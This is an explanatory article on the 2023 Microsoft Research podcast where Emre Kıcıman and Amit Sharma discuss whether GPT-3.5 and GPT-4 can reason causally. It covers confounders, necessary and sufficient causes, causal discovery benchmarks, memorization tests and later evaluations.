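# Emre Kıcıman and Amit Sharma on causal reasoning in large language models: the 2023 Microsoft Research Podcast

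## What was the conversation about, and what is causal reasoning?

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, such as whether a drug cures an illness or why a particular machine broke down. On 8 June 2023, the Microsoft Research Podcast published an episode about whether large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text, can reason causally. The episode is part of the series *AI Frontiers* (2023), in which Ashley Llorens, an AI scientist and engineer at Microsoft, talks with colleagues about the newest models. His guests were Emre Kıcıman, from the Microsoft Research lab in Redmond, Washington, and Amit Sharma, who joined from Microsoft Research India in Bangalore. That April, they had released a paper with Robert Ness and Chenhao Tan, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, and much of the conversation is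 about its experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

GPT-4 prompted the series. OpenAI had released the model a few months earlier, and Llorens opened by saying that it puzzled him. Depending on what he asked, GPT-4 could appear to do something like causal reasoning, which he had not expected from a network that works by analysing and generating statistical patterns. A year before, he would have called the skill uniquely human.

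### The two researchers

Kıcıman came to causality from computer systems research. For his doctorate at Stanford, he used machine learning to find faults in large internet services. The field's reputation was so poor at the time that his advisers kept the phrase "artificial intelligence" out of his thesis, fearing he would not get a job. At Microsoft he moved on to social media data. In *What's Your Story*, Microsoft Research's series of career interviews, he recalls a conference where almost every speaker presented a fascinating finding about how people make friends or how disease spreads, then closed with a slide conceding that correlation is not causation. He decided that day to learn causal inference, a set of methods for drawing causal conclusions from data under stated assumptions. He and Sharma later created DoWhy, an open-source software library for causal inference. By March 2026,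 when he spoke at MIT's *AI4 Society Seminar*, he was a Partner Research Manager at Microsoft and head of research for Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning, which Microsoft describes as a service that lets organisations adapt language models to their own data.

Sharma earned his doctorate in computer science at Cornell and was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft's New York lab before joining its lab in India. His profile page, *Amit Sharma*, describes his approach as studying an algorithm the way one would study a medical treatment, by asking what it changes. He gives the example of recommender systems. A shopper who clicks on a recommended book might have looked for it anyway, so clicks can overstate a recommender's effect. People commonly credit these systems with 30 to 80 percent of online activity, but Sharma's research estimates that e-commerce recommenders such as Amazon's cause less than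 10 percent of traffic.

### First reactions to the models

Llorens asked both guests what had surprised them. Kıcıman described a "weird mind space" in which he relied on GPT-4 and expected it to work, yet did not quite believe it could do what it was doing. He had changed his mind about such models twice.

The first change came before Kıcıman had used GPT-4, when he read academic work showing that transformers, the type of neural network behind the GPT models, can represent Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules, and it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. He concluded that "all bets are off" because, if the architecture could represent such programs, GPT-4 might have learned them, though nobody knew whether it had.

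He named no paper, but Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved a result of this sort in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*. They assumed that the network computes with unlimited precision, which no real computer does, and they noted that being able to represent any algorithm does not ensure being able to learn one in practice. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, later proved that a single fixed transformer of finite precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it writes out its intermediate steps, whereas a system that combines transformers with a memory and simple tools can imitate any Turing machine. That limit applies to inputs that grow without bound, so it has little bearing on a one-line question about smoking. Whether a model can learn the algorithm matters more here,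 but theorists have studied it less. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), much of the literature has studied what transformers can express, with only some exceptions on what they can learn. Kıcıman's inference still holds up, because the theory removed one reason for ruling causal reasoning out and he concluded only that one should keep an open mind.

His second change of mind was about his own field. When GPT models began to do well on some causal tasks, he assumed they would fit into the existing routine, in which someone brings a causal question and the analyst runs the standard procedure. Then he read *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (2023), by Peter Lee, Carey Goldberg and Isaac Kohane. Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, had early access to GPT-4, and the three wrote the book before the model's public release. Kıcıman was struck by vignettes in which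 Lee had GPT-4 diagnose a patient from health records, explain counterfactual scenarios (what would have happened if something had gone differently) and think through why a doctor might have made a misdiagnosis. These tasks didn't fit neatly into researchers' existing categories, such as estimating the size of an effect or discovering which variables influence which. He said that people who can ask in ordinary language will ask much more than that, and that the field would have to make sure the answers were correct. A selection of conversations can show that people want to ask such questions, but not how often the model answers them correctly.

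In December 2022, when ChatGPT was new and everyone seemed to be posting about it, Sharma was, in his own word, "smug". He knew that causality requires data from interventions, where someone changes a thing and watches what follows, and language models had only observations to learn from. So he expected ChatGPT to fail. He asked it whether smoking causes lung cancer, and it gave the right answer. Thinking that perhaps this fact was too common, he asked whether lung cancer causes smoking, and ChatGPT correctly said no. He went through the other causal relationships that his field usually discusses and found the accuracy "astounding". The explanations almost made him believe that he was dealing with a causal agent. He slept poorly for a few nights, wondering what he was going to do as a researcher now.

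Reversing the question was a good check, since a program that merely linked "smoking" with "lung cancer" would have said yes both times. Still, these were informal trials on some of the most written-about relationships in medicine. Sharma's original reasoning also had a gap. A language model learns from text without intervening in anything, but much of that text was written by people who had intervened, or who had read the work of those who had, so a model can pick up the conclusion of an experiment without running it. In their experiments, the two researchers had to consider how much of a model's success comes from such recall.

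### Causal graphs and confounders

Researchers who study causality usually write down their beliefs about a situation as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. An arrow from smoking to lung cancer means that changing people's smoking, while leaving the rest of the diagram alone, would change the rate of lung cancer. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, that one thing has no direct effect on another, and it is often a stronger claim than including one.

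The graph is useful when a third variable interferes. Kıcıman's example in *What's Your Story* is a study from the late 1990s which found that children who slept with night lights were more likely to become short-sighted. The news media took it up, but the night lights were not the cause. Short-sighted parents were more likely to install night lights, and they also passed short-sightedness on to their children genetically. In the graph, arrows run from the parents' eyesight to both the night light and the child's eyesight, with no arrow between the latter two. A variable like the parents' eyesight, which influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, is called a confounder.

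An invented example shows how strong the illusion can be. Suppose that half of all families have short-sighted parents, and that 80 percent of those families use night lights, compared with 20 percent of the others. Suppose also that half the children of short-sighted parents become short-sighted, compared with 10 percent of other children, whether or not they have a night light. Then 42 percent of the children with night lights become short-sighted, compared with 18 percent of those without, even though the lights have no effect. An analyst who compares children within each kind of family finds no difference, because the rate is 50 percent with or without a night light in one group and 10 percent with or without one in the other. Statisticians call this kind of comparison adjusting for a confounder. To make it, the analyst has to suspect that the parents' eyesight matters and have a record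 of it.

### Two distinctions

Llorens asked Kıcıman what kinds of causal reasoning there are, and Kıcıman answered with two distinctions from near the start of the paper he co-wrote.

He first separated data-driven analysis from logic-based reasoning. Suppose an engineer wants to understand computer crashes. Using data, the engineer would collect records from thousands of machines and estimate how much more often those with full disks crash, adjusting for confounders such as the machines' age. Using logic, the engineer would start from statements about how the system works. If a program stops when it cannot write to the disk, the disk was full, and the program would have kept running with free space, then the full disk caused it to stop. This reasoning uses no statistics, but its conclusion depends on whether the statements are true and complete.

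The other distinction is between general and actual causality. General causality is about whether one kind of thing tends to cause another, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. Actual causality is about the cause of one particular event. Kıcıman's example is whether smoking caused the lung cancer of a man called Bob, who smoked. The general link between smoking and lung cancer doesn't settle this, because Bob may also have spent thirty years working with asbestos.

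Researchers can study either kind of causality with data or logic, but they mostly use data for general causality and logic for actual causality. A court deciding Bob's case would want both the facts about Bob and the statistics on smokers and asbestos workers.

Sharma pointed out that people ask about actual causality, the question of why a particular event happened, all the time. An engineer whose system has just failed, for example, wants to know why this failure happened and has little interest in why systems fail in general. Yet, oddly, researchers in health and economics mostly discuss general phenomena, and the theories of actual causality were hard to put to use. Theorists struggled to define exactly what should count as a cause. The problems also come as a story in English or a computer's error log, which somebody has to translate into formal logic before any method applies, so a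 program that takes plain English caught Sharma's attention.

### Why data alone may not reveal direction

Sharma's smugness in December 2022 had a sound basis in mathematics, and two variables are enough to show it. Call them X and Y, and let each be either 1 (it happens) or 0 (it does not). Suppose that X causes Y, that X happens half the time, and that Y follows in 80 percent of the cases where X happens and in 20 percent of the cases where it does not:

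P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8, P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2

The bar means "given that". Multiplying these probabilities gives the share of cases in each combination. For example, X and Y happen together in 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of all cases.

| | Y=1 | Y=0 |
|---|---|---|
| X=1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X=0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Now suppose Y causes X instead, with the same numbers. Y happens half the time, and X follows in 80 percent of the cases with Y and 20 percent of those without. Both happen in 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of cases, Y happens alone in 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and all four entries in the table come out the same as before. Someone who observes only X and Y sees just this table, and a million more observations would only estimate the same four numbers more precisely.

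But the two models predict different results when someone intervenes. Suppose an experimenter forces X to be 1 in every case. If X causes Y, Y now happens 80 percent of the time, but if Y causes X, Y still happens 50 percent of the time. A doctor or minister deciding whether to act on X needs to know which model is true, and can't learn that from the table.

The symmetrical numbers make the arithmetic easy, but the problem does not depend on them. Any table for two variables can be factored either way, since P(X) × P(Y | X) and P(Y) × P(X | Y) are always equal. A hidden confounder with arrows to both X and Y could also produce the same table.

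With more variables, data can sometimes reveal more about which causes which. Rain and a garden sprinkler both wet the grass. If the sprinkler runs on a timer, the two are unrelated in the full records but related on mornings when the grass is wet, because the absence of rain then points to the sprinkler. This pattern fits a causal graph with arrows from both to the wet grass, but not a chain from one through the grass to the other. Causal discovery algorithms, which try to work out which variables cause which, have searched data for such patterns for decades. As Kıcıman explained in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, they narrow the possibilities to a set of plausible graphs but typically cannot settle whether A causes B or B causes A for a few remaining pairs. Some methods go further by assuming a particular mathematical form for the relationship, but the data alone do not supply that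 assumption either.

At that point a person has to step in. If the analyst is told that X is "it rained this morning" and Y is "people in the street are carrying umbrellas", they can tell which causes which, because they know from outside the table that handing out umbrellas does not bring rain. In an interview for the Causal Bandits Podcast's *Open Source Causal AI & The Generative Revolution*, Kıcıman said, "You can't get causality just from the data." Until recently, he added, researchers had to tell people to work out the missing assumptions without any help from a computer.

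Kıcıman and Sharma saw a use for language models here. LLMs are trained on a great deal of what people have written about rain, umbrellas, lungs and cigarettes, and a program can query them. Kıcıman said this gave analysts "some sort of programmatic access" to common sense and expert knowledge for the first time. He still held this view in the abstract for his 2026 talk at MIT. There he called the slow work of getting assumptions from experts a bottleneck to the wider use of causal methods, and proposed using LLMs to reduce the effort without replacing the experts.

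## What did they say GPT-4 could do, and how had they tested it?

Kıcıman and Sharma described two main abilities in the podcast. GPT-4 could usually judge whether an action in a short story had caused what happened next. It could also identify which of two familiar things causes the other, more accurately than the best statistical methods. The story contains most of the information needed for the first task, but judging whether altitude affects temperature, for example, requires prior knowledge of the world.

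### Necessary and sufficient causes

An action is a necessary cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. An action is a sufficient cause if it brings about the event regardless of what else happens.

In Sharma's example, Alice catches a ball. If she had missed, the ball would have hit a brick wall, and beyond the wall was a window. Most people's first thought is that Alice did not save the window, because the wall would have stopped the ball anyway. There are four possibilities:

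| | The wall stands | The wall collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice catches the ball | Window safe | Window safe |
| Alice misses the ball | Window safe | Window breaks |

The catch was necessary if the window would have broken without it. With the wall still standing, the window would have been safe anyway, so Alice was not a necessary cause. The catch was sufficient if it keeps the window safe whatever else happens. It does so even if the wall collapses, so Alice was a sufficient cause. "Whatever else happens" can't be taken quite literally, since somebody might throw a second ball, so the reader has to decide which changes are worth considering.

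Philosophers have argued over this story for years. David Lewis, who credits it to Michael McDermott, wrote in *Causation as Influence* that people can reasonably say either that the catch kept the window safe or that it did not, depending on how seriously they take the possibility that the ball would have cleared the wall or smashed through it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach a similar view in *Causes and Explanations*, where the catch is a cause if the wall's absence is a reasonable scenario, but not if everyone takes the wall for granted. Asking separately about necessity and sufficiency avoids some of this dispute, because each question can have a clear answer even when "did Alice save the window?" does not.

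In formal logic, Alice's story needs only one rule, that the window is safe if Alice catches the ball or the wall stands. Other stories need more than that. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks a bottle a moment before Billy's rock would have broken it. Her throw fails the but-for test, though she plainly broke the bottle. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) sets out a definition by Halpern and Pearl that handles this case by letting the researcher hold some facts fixed while taking the action away. In the actual events, Billy's rock hit nothing. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy's throw is taken away, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

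GPT-4 did not seem to need a problem translated into logic first. Sharma said it went straight from a vague story in English to an answer in English, "sidestepping the logical reasoning".

### The 86 percent result

GPT-4 got about 86 percent of these questions right. Sharma said that GPT-3.5 failed to identify the causes, though he gave no score for it.

Researchers had collected the stories because they pose problems for simple definitions of a cause. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of difficult reasoning problems from Google, reused them and described how the test was built. It had 15 stories, each with one question about necessity and one about sufficiency. GPT-4's score therefore means about 26 right answers out of 30, where guessing would give 15. GPT-4 clearly did better than chance, but with so few questions, the 95 percent confidence interval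 for its score runs from roughly 70 to 95 percent.

GPT-4 might also have already read the answers. Lewis's essay discusses the ball and the window, and the test included a version of another story from the essay, in which two people flip switches and a third gets an electric shock. So Kıcıman, Sharma and their co-authors wrote 14 new stories set in a chemistry laboratory, with reagents, crystals and test tubes, and 28 questions about them. Sharma said that the results were the same.

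Because the researchers had adapted the new stories from old ones, GPT-4 might still have recognised their structure, even though it could not have been reciting them. In one original, Alice and Bob both order Carol to fire at a window on the left, and Alice's commands always trump Bob's. Carol fires, and the window shatters. In the new version, set in a laboratory, Sam and Riya both order Frank to break the test tube on the left, and Sam's commands always trump Riya's.

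The 2023 answer key wrongly listed Alice as a necessary cause in this story. Bob had given the same order, so Carol would have fired without Alice's. The key's answer about Sam had the same mistake. Kazemi and colleagues had three experts in causal reasoning review all 58 questions, and the experts changed six answers. Two changes corrected this mistake, and the other four came with changes to the stories. For example, the story about a neighbour whose unwatered flowers died had not specified that the weather was hot. Four of the six changed answers were among the original 30 questions, and GPT-4 had got about four of those 30 wrong. Its real accuracy could be several points above or below 86 percent, depending on how it answered the four questions whose answers changed.

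### How classical causal discovery works

The other main experiments were about causal discovery, which usually deals with general causality. Classical algorithms look for cases of statistical independence, where knowing one variable doesn't help you predict another.

One of the oldest is the PC algorithm, which the *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* explains. Take the rain and the sprinkler again, and add a postman who later walks across the lawn and whose shoes get wet only from the grass. Someone has recorded all four things on several hundred mornings. The algorithm then works like this:

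1. It joins every pair of variables with a plain line, which makes six lines.
2. It removes the line between any two variables that are independent. Rain and the timed sprinkler are.
3. It removes the line between any two that become independent among mornings when the grass was in the same state. If the grass was wet, knowing that it rained says nothing more about the postman's shoes, and the same is true of the sprinkler. Three lines are left, joining the grass to each of the others.
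4. It looks for directions. Rain and the sprinkler become related on mornings with wet grass, so, as before, both arrows must point to the grass.
5. The last arrow must run from the grass to the shoes. If it ran the other way, rain and wet shoes would be separate causes of wet grass and would be unrelated overall, but the records show that they go together.

The algorithm has found every arrow without any information about what rain is. To do so, it assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that no related variables look independent because two effects happen to cancel out.

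If the sprinkler is missing from the records, the same algorithm can't find the direction of a single arrow. Rain, wet grass and wet shoes are all related, but rain and wet shoes become independent when the state of the grass is held fixed. *MRPC*, a paper on causal discovery software, shows that three graphs fit any three variables related in this way. In the first, rain wets the grass, which wets the shoes. In the second, wet shoes wet the grass, which causes rain. In the third, wet grass causes both the rain and the wet shoes. A child could pick the right graph, but the algorithm has only columns of numbers, so it returns lines without arrowheads.

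With only two variables, the analyst has to assume something about the form of their relationship. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025), Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, including Sharma, mention methods that assume additive noise, meaning that the effect equals some function of the cause plus random variation unrelated to the cause. Such an equation usually fits the data in only one direction, and the analyst takes that direction as the causal one. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred direction may be wrong too.

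### Answering from the names

In the discovery experiments, GPT-4 worked from the variables' names. According to *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (2024), a survey of the field, the main difference is that traditional methods rely solely on data values, while an LLM can also use variable names and the context of the problem.

A standard test is the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, in which a method must identify the cause in each of 108 pairs of variables. Zhou and colleagues (2023) collected the reported scores in *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models*. GPT-4 scored 96 percent, GPT-3.5 scored 81 percent, and the better of the two data-driven methods in their comparison scored 83 percent. On relationships between medical conditions involved in neuropathic pain, which comes from damaged nerves, GPT-4 scored 78 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 71 percent. Kıcıman said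 in the Microsoft Research episode that the LLM had beaten the state of the art. Of the two GPT models, only GPT-4 did so on the Tübingen pairs.

*Causal Parrots* (2023), a more sceptical paper, argues that a high score on these pairs does not show that an LLM can do causal inference, especially when the LLM has not used the data. It also quotes the people who compiled the pairs as saying they do not guarantee that every answer is correct.

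### The prompts

Sharma and his colleagues tried several wordings. He started in December 2022 with a simple question, "does changing A cause a change in B". For altitude and temperature, the question was whether changing the altitude changes the temperature. To find out which one caused the other, he had to ask again with the two reversed.

Then they added the line "you are an expert in causal reasoning" to the system prompt, the general instructions a model receives before the conversation begins. Accuracy rose by 5 percentage points on the datasets they were testing. Sharma found this shocking, and it is odd, since the line contains no information about altitude, temperature or anything else in the questions. Llorens suggested that the context changes the probabilities of the words the model generates. Sharma said that perhaps they were really testing the model and the prompt together.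 That raised the problem of robustness, because a user who words the question differently may get a worse answer. Trying several prompts on the same questions and keeping the best one is also risky, since some of its advantage may be luck.

Their final prompt put both directions in one question and asked which was more likely. It also asked the model to explain its reasoning step by step. Some versions had a third option for no causal relationship. Accuracy went up again, though Sharma gave no figure. He thought comparing two options might be easier than judging each one alone. Other researchers used a similar prompt in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025). It also casts the model as an expert, offers both directions and asks for step-by-step thinking, but adds a "do not know" option.

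Multiple-choice tests can make a model look better than it is. If every pair in a test has a causal link, the model only has to find the direction, not recognise when two things are unrelated. Zhou and colleagues describe later experiments in which ChatGPT identified causal pairs well but non-causal pairs poorly, and they conclude that tests using only multiple choice had overestimated its ability. Failing to recognise unrelated pairs is a serious weakness when drawing a causal graph, because most pairs of variables in a large graph have no arrow between them.

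The researchers hadn't planned to learn from the model's explanations, but the neuropathic pain questions were full of terms such as "radiculopathy" and "lumbago", which Sharma admitted he and his colleagues didn't understand. Reading the explanations let them learn the concepts and consider whether the reasoning made sense. He added that non-experts like them might be fooled, whereas a doctor could spot a bad explanation and know not to trust the answer. It is harder to know whether an explanation describes how the model actually reached its answer.

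One of GPT-4's mistakes was partly due to an ambiguous question. It was asked about the causal direction between ozone and radiation, and it chose the one that the benchmark counted as wrong. Kıcıman explained that the direction depends on where the ozone is. At ground level in a city, sunlight drives the chemical reactions that make ozone out of pollution, so radiation affects ozone. In the stratosphere, ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so ozone affects how much radiation reaches the ground. When the researchers asked whether the question was ambiguous, GPT-4 described both cases. Kıcıman took this as a sign that better questioning could remove some errors. But the researchers already knew that this answer was marked wrong. To find out whether the follow-up question helps in general, they would also have to ask it after correct answers and see how often GPT-4 reports an ambiguity that isn't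 there.

### Checking what the tests measured

Kıcıman wanted the experiments to have construct validity, meaning that they measured what the researchers thought they were measuring. The biggest danger was that the models had memorized the answers to benchmark questions they had seen in training. The researchers used three kinds of control.

They tested for memorization by giving a model the first few columns of a dataset, including the row numbers and variable names, and asking it to fill in the rest. On the Tübingen pairs, according to Zhou and colleagues, GPT-3.5 recalled 58 percent of the remaining cells and 19 percent of the rows without error. GPT-4 recalled 61 percent of the cells and 25 percent of the rows. A model could not work out that much of the table by reasoning, so the dataset was very probably in the training data.

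Zhou and colleagues see a promising sign in the gap between the 25 percent of rows the model reproduced and the 96 percent of questions it answered correctly. But the gap doesn't have to come from reasoning, because a model can learn that altitude affects temperature from a geography textbook without having seen the benchmark. The model may also have memorized rows that it failed to reproduce. Srivastava and colleagues make the same point about their own later memorization tests, saying that low scores do not conclusively rule out memorization.

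The laboratory stories were the clearest example of a new dataset. Because the researchers had just written them, their exact wording could not have been in GPT-4's training data, though stories with the same structure could have been. A new dataset helps less with causal discovery if it covers well-known relationships, because a model trained on text about altitude and temperature can recall the answer even when the question is new.

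The researchers also deleted words from their questions to see which deletions would make the model answer wrongly. They expected it to be confused when a key word was missing and to recover when an unimportant one was. For example, if GPT-4 still gave the benchmark's answer to the question about altitude and temperature with "altitude" missing, it might be recognising the question from its training. If it made a mistake because a "the" was missing, its ability would be fragile. The test shows which words the answer depends on, but a program that looked up "altitude" and "temperature" in a table of known causes would also pass.

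Kıcıman said the causal discovery experiments could show whether a model that had seen a fact could transform it and combine it into the right answer in a given context, but not how likely the model was to have memorized any particular fact. He did not claim to have separated recall from reasoning in these experiments. Later researchers have gone further in testing the two separately.

### What Kıcıman thought the model was doing

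Kıcıman thought the model stored common sense and expert knowledge from the internet and could recognise when to bring up a fact. For example, if a question mentions a doctor who may not have washed their hands, the important thing is that a patient might get an infection. If the person isn't a doctor, something else may matter more. He didn't know whether the model picked out the relevant relationship by probability or by "some more sophisticated reasoning". He was impressed that it could answer questions in ordinary language using facts it had probably seen in tables or graphs.

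This account fits the discovery experiments well. It fits the ball and the window less well, because no fact about the world determines whether Alice was a necessary cause. GPT-4 had to work that out from the story or recognise a story of the same type. That makes the 86 percent result more interesting than the discovery results as evidence of reasoning, though it comes from only 30 questions.

Kıcıman also said that the LLM was "not doing the same task" as data-driven methods. A statistical algorithm can analyse measurements of something that nobody has named or understood, while GPT-4 was answering from what people already knew. He did not think the model could identify a causal relationship in a phenomenon that had never been studied. So the 96 percent score is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would do on scientific questions that researchers can't yet answer.

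Srivastava and colleagues point out, however, that scientific studies often combine familiar variables with new ones, and that even a model that had only memorized facts could fill in the familiar part of the graph. Kıcıman said an analyst can run the statistical algorithm first and ask the LLM about the arrows the algorithm could not orient, or start with the LLM's graph and then go to the data.

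## How far can the models' causal answers be trusted?

In the Microsoft Research episode, Kıcıman and Sharma gave only scattered cautions about how much an analyst should rely on a causal arrow from GPT-4. Kıcıman relied on GPT-4 without quite believing in it, and ChatGPT's explanations had nearly convinced Sharma. Both men had studied causality for years and were still tempted to trust the models, so a newcomer probably would be too. Sharma also warned that the answers might depend on the prompt.

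### Catching mistakes from the explanations

Sharma's main safeguard was the explanation that comes with a model's answer. He expected that a doctor could check the explanation, even if it might fool a non-expert, but he described no experiment in which doctors tried to do so.

Some mistakes are easy to catch this way. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, asked six LLMs about the Asia graph, a standard eight-variable example about lung disease. Several of the weaker models made a mistake that a doctor would spot at once. They drew an arrow directly from smoking to breathlessness, even when the descriptions they received explained that smoking acts through disease.

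A model's causal answers are harder to judge when experts disagree about the right answer. One of the graphs Srivastava and colleagues used shows how features of the brain relate to Alzheimer's disease. Five specialists had each drawn a version, and the versions differed so much that the graph's makers kept any arrow that at least two of them had drawn. An explanation that convinced one specialist might have looked wrong to another.

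An explanation can also be medically sound but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. People give unfaithful explanations too. In the Causal Bandits Podcast's *Causality, LLMs & Abstractions* (2023), the host, Alex Molak, recalled Michael Gazzaniga's experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres were no longer connected. The researchers showed an object to only one of a patient's eyes, then asked why something had happened. The patients gave plausible causes, unaware that the object had prompted their answer. Molak's guest, Matej Zečević, a causality researcher at TU Darmstadt, replied that people could accept a system they can't see inside, as long as its explanations are faithful. A doctor can check whether an explanation is medically sound but not whether it is faithful, and an unfaithful one gives little idea of how the model will handle the next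 patient.

Patel and colleagues asked each model how likely a direct causal link was and, separately, how likely it was that there was no such link. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but often did not. The researchers counted contradictory or borderline answers as "uncertain". When they penalised uncertainty as heavily as a mistake, GPT-4o's score fell by about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scores of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed near 1. Anyone can ask a question both ways without an expert's help, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

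### Familiar graphs and new ones

In October 2025, Sharma and the rest of Srivastava's team gave a much stronger warning. They argued that researchers had overestimated how well LLMs do causal discovery by testing them on graphs from the 1990s, which the models had probably memorized.

Their evidence uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of proposed arrows that are right) with recall (the share of true arrows that the method finds):

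F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 1 means a perfect graph or a perfect list of variables. Given only the name of a standard dataset called Alarm, GPT-4 listed its variables with a score of 1.00. Given the variables of the Asia graph, it drew every arrow correctly. The Alarm result is the better evidence of memorization, because a model could infer Asia's arrows from medical knowledge, but nobody could work out a dataset's variables from its title. Memorization was uneven, though, since GPT-4 scored only 0.06 on another standard dataset, Insurance, when given just the name.

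The team then collected four graphs that experts had drawn more recently, and used a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in 2021. One was the Alzheimer's graph, two were about COVID-19 (one on the lungs, the other on complications throughout the body), and one was about bus delays in Sweden. The graph on complications has 63 variables, and the others have 11 each. When given only the graphs' names and asked to list their variables, GPT-4 scored zero for every graph.

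The team compared several ways of recovering the arrows. The pairwise method from 2023 asks about every pair of variables. A newer method, called breadth-first search, works outwards through the graph and needs far fewer questions. These are the F1 scores on data with non-linear relationships:

| Method | COVID-19, lungs | Alzheimer's | Bus delays | COVID-19, complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
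| LLM, pairwise | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.29 | Not run |
| LLM, breadth-first | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Best data-only method | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| LLM and data combined (better of two versions) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The pairwise method, which had beaten the data-driven methods on the Tübingen pairs, did clearly worse than the best of them on two of these graphs and barely better on the third. The COVID-19 lung graph has 20 true arrows. The team's reported precision and recall imply that the pairwise method proposed about 27 arrows, 7 of them right, while the breadth-first method proposed 10, 9 of them right. Both methods used the same model, so Sharma's caution about prompts applies to whole graphs as well as to single questions.

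The combined method starts from the breadth-first graph and then runs the PC algorithm. The algorithm must keep every line the LLM proposed, along with its direction, even if the data show that the two variables are independent. It determines the rest of the graph from the data. On the lung graph, this produced about 25 arrows, 16 of them correct. The method found more of the true arrows but also included more false ones.

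These gains depend partly on the data. Where the team lacked the original records, they generated artificial ones from the experts' graphs, and these are cleaner than real hospital data. When they made the relationships linear, the combined method scored 0.61 on the lung graph, barely better than the LLM alone, and only tied with the PC algorithm on the bus graph. No method came close to recovering the 63-variable graph.

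The team also gave the algorithm lists of arrows to rule out. The experts' list of impossible arrows raised the bus score from 0.67 to 0.70. But scores on the other two small graphs fell when the team ruled out a random selection of the pairs that the LLM had left unconnected. A missing arrow in an LLM's graph is therefore weak evidence that there is no causal link.

All the models in the study were old by 2026. The team also tried GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, with broadly similar results for the combined method, but nothing newer. Patel and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, and its score was nearly perfect, but they tested it only on the Asia graph, which GPT-4 had already memorized. Their fullest descriptions of the variables also contained hints about the arrows, which helped weaker models a great deal. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.29 with the variables' names alone and 0.84 with the fullest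 descriptions. GPT-5.2 may well be much better than GPT-4 at drawing new graphs, but a test on such a familiar graph can't show whether it is.

### Working through stated rules

Researchers can make recall less useful by putting all the necessary facts in the question. CLadder, a program released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions that each describe a causal graph, usually give some probabilities, and ask what follows. It calculates the correct answers using the formal theory of causality. In the tasks discussed in the podcast, GPT-4 instead either relied on general knowledge about the world or judged a short story that contained no numbers.

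Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLadder questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). GPT-4 got 71 percent right. GPT-5.5 got 81 percent when it answered directly and 95 percent with reasoning switched on, which lets a model work through intermediate steps first. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.2 from 76 to 92 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol from 84 to 94 percent. GPT-5.5 did just as well on an older set of questions whose causal relationships contradict common sense, so it wasn't relying only on familiar facts.

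Clarke and colleagues nevertheless doubt that these scores show causal reasoning, because CLadder's questions contain shortcuts. Many give the probability of an outcome with and without an action, then ask whether the action would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer to these questions, but often doesn't in real life. In the night-light example, the same comparison would have led to the wrong conclusion that the lights had an effect.

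To test how well shortcuts alone could work, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. They gave it only surface features, such as the length of the question, certain phrases and comparisons between a few of the numbers. It got 87 percent of the answers right, more than GPT-5.6 Sol did with reasoning off. They also trained four small and medium-sized LLMs on up to 16,000 CLadder questions, which raised the models' scores from between 52 and 64 percent to over 94 percent.

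Next, they deleted text that a formal solution needs. Removing the background conditions, the causal graph or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers don't say whether these models had reasoning switched on. The small drop is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because someone who gets two probabilities and no graph may reasonably assume that there is no confounder and compare the probabilities, which is usually enough in CLadder. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, the models had too little information to calculate an answer but still did 11 to 21 points better than chance, which is harder to explain.

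Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. GPT-5.2, apparently with reasoning off, answered one question correctly in all 100 trials. When the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", it got almost every trial wrong. It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8 percent of the time. Kıcıman and Sharma had looked for this kind of fragility in 2023 by deleting words from their own questions.

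Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on CounterBench, a separate set of questions about what would have happened if something had been different. All the commercial models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent; random guessing would score 50. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better with reasoning on.

The researchers conclude that the models probably saw CLadder questions in training and learned the shortcuts. They infer this because the data circulated widely and newer models score higher, but newer models are also more capable in general. Two of their results fit the explanation poorly. The random forest scored 79 percent on CounterBench, so models that had learned its shortcuts should have beaten chance there too. And on CLadder counterfactuals with no element of chance, the random forest scored 49 percent while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94 percent. Either another shortcut or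 reasoning might explain GPT-5.5's score. The commercial models were also tested on CounterBench with what the researchers label a "one-word prompt", and the test would be worth repeating with an ordinary one.

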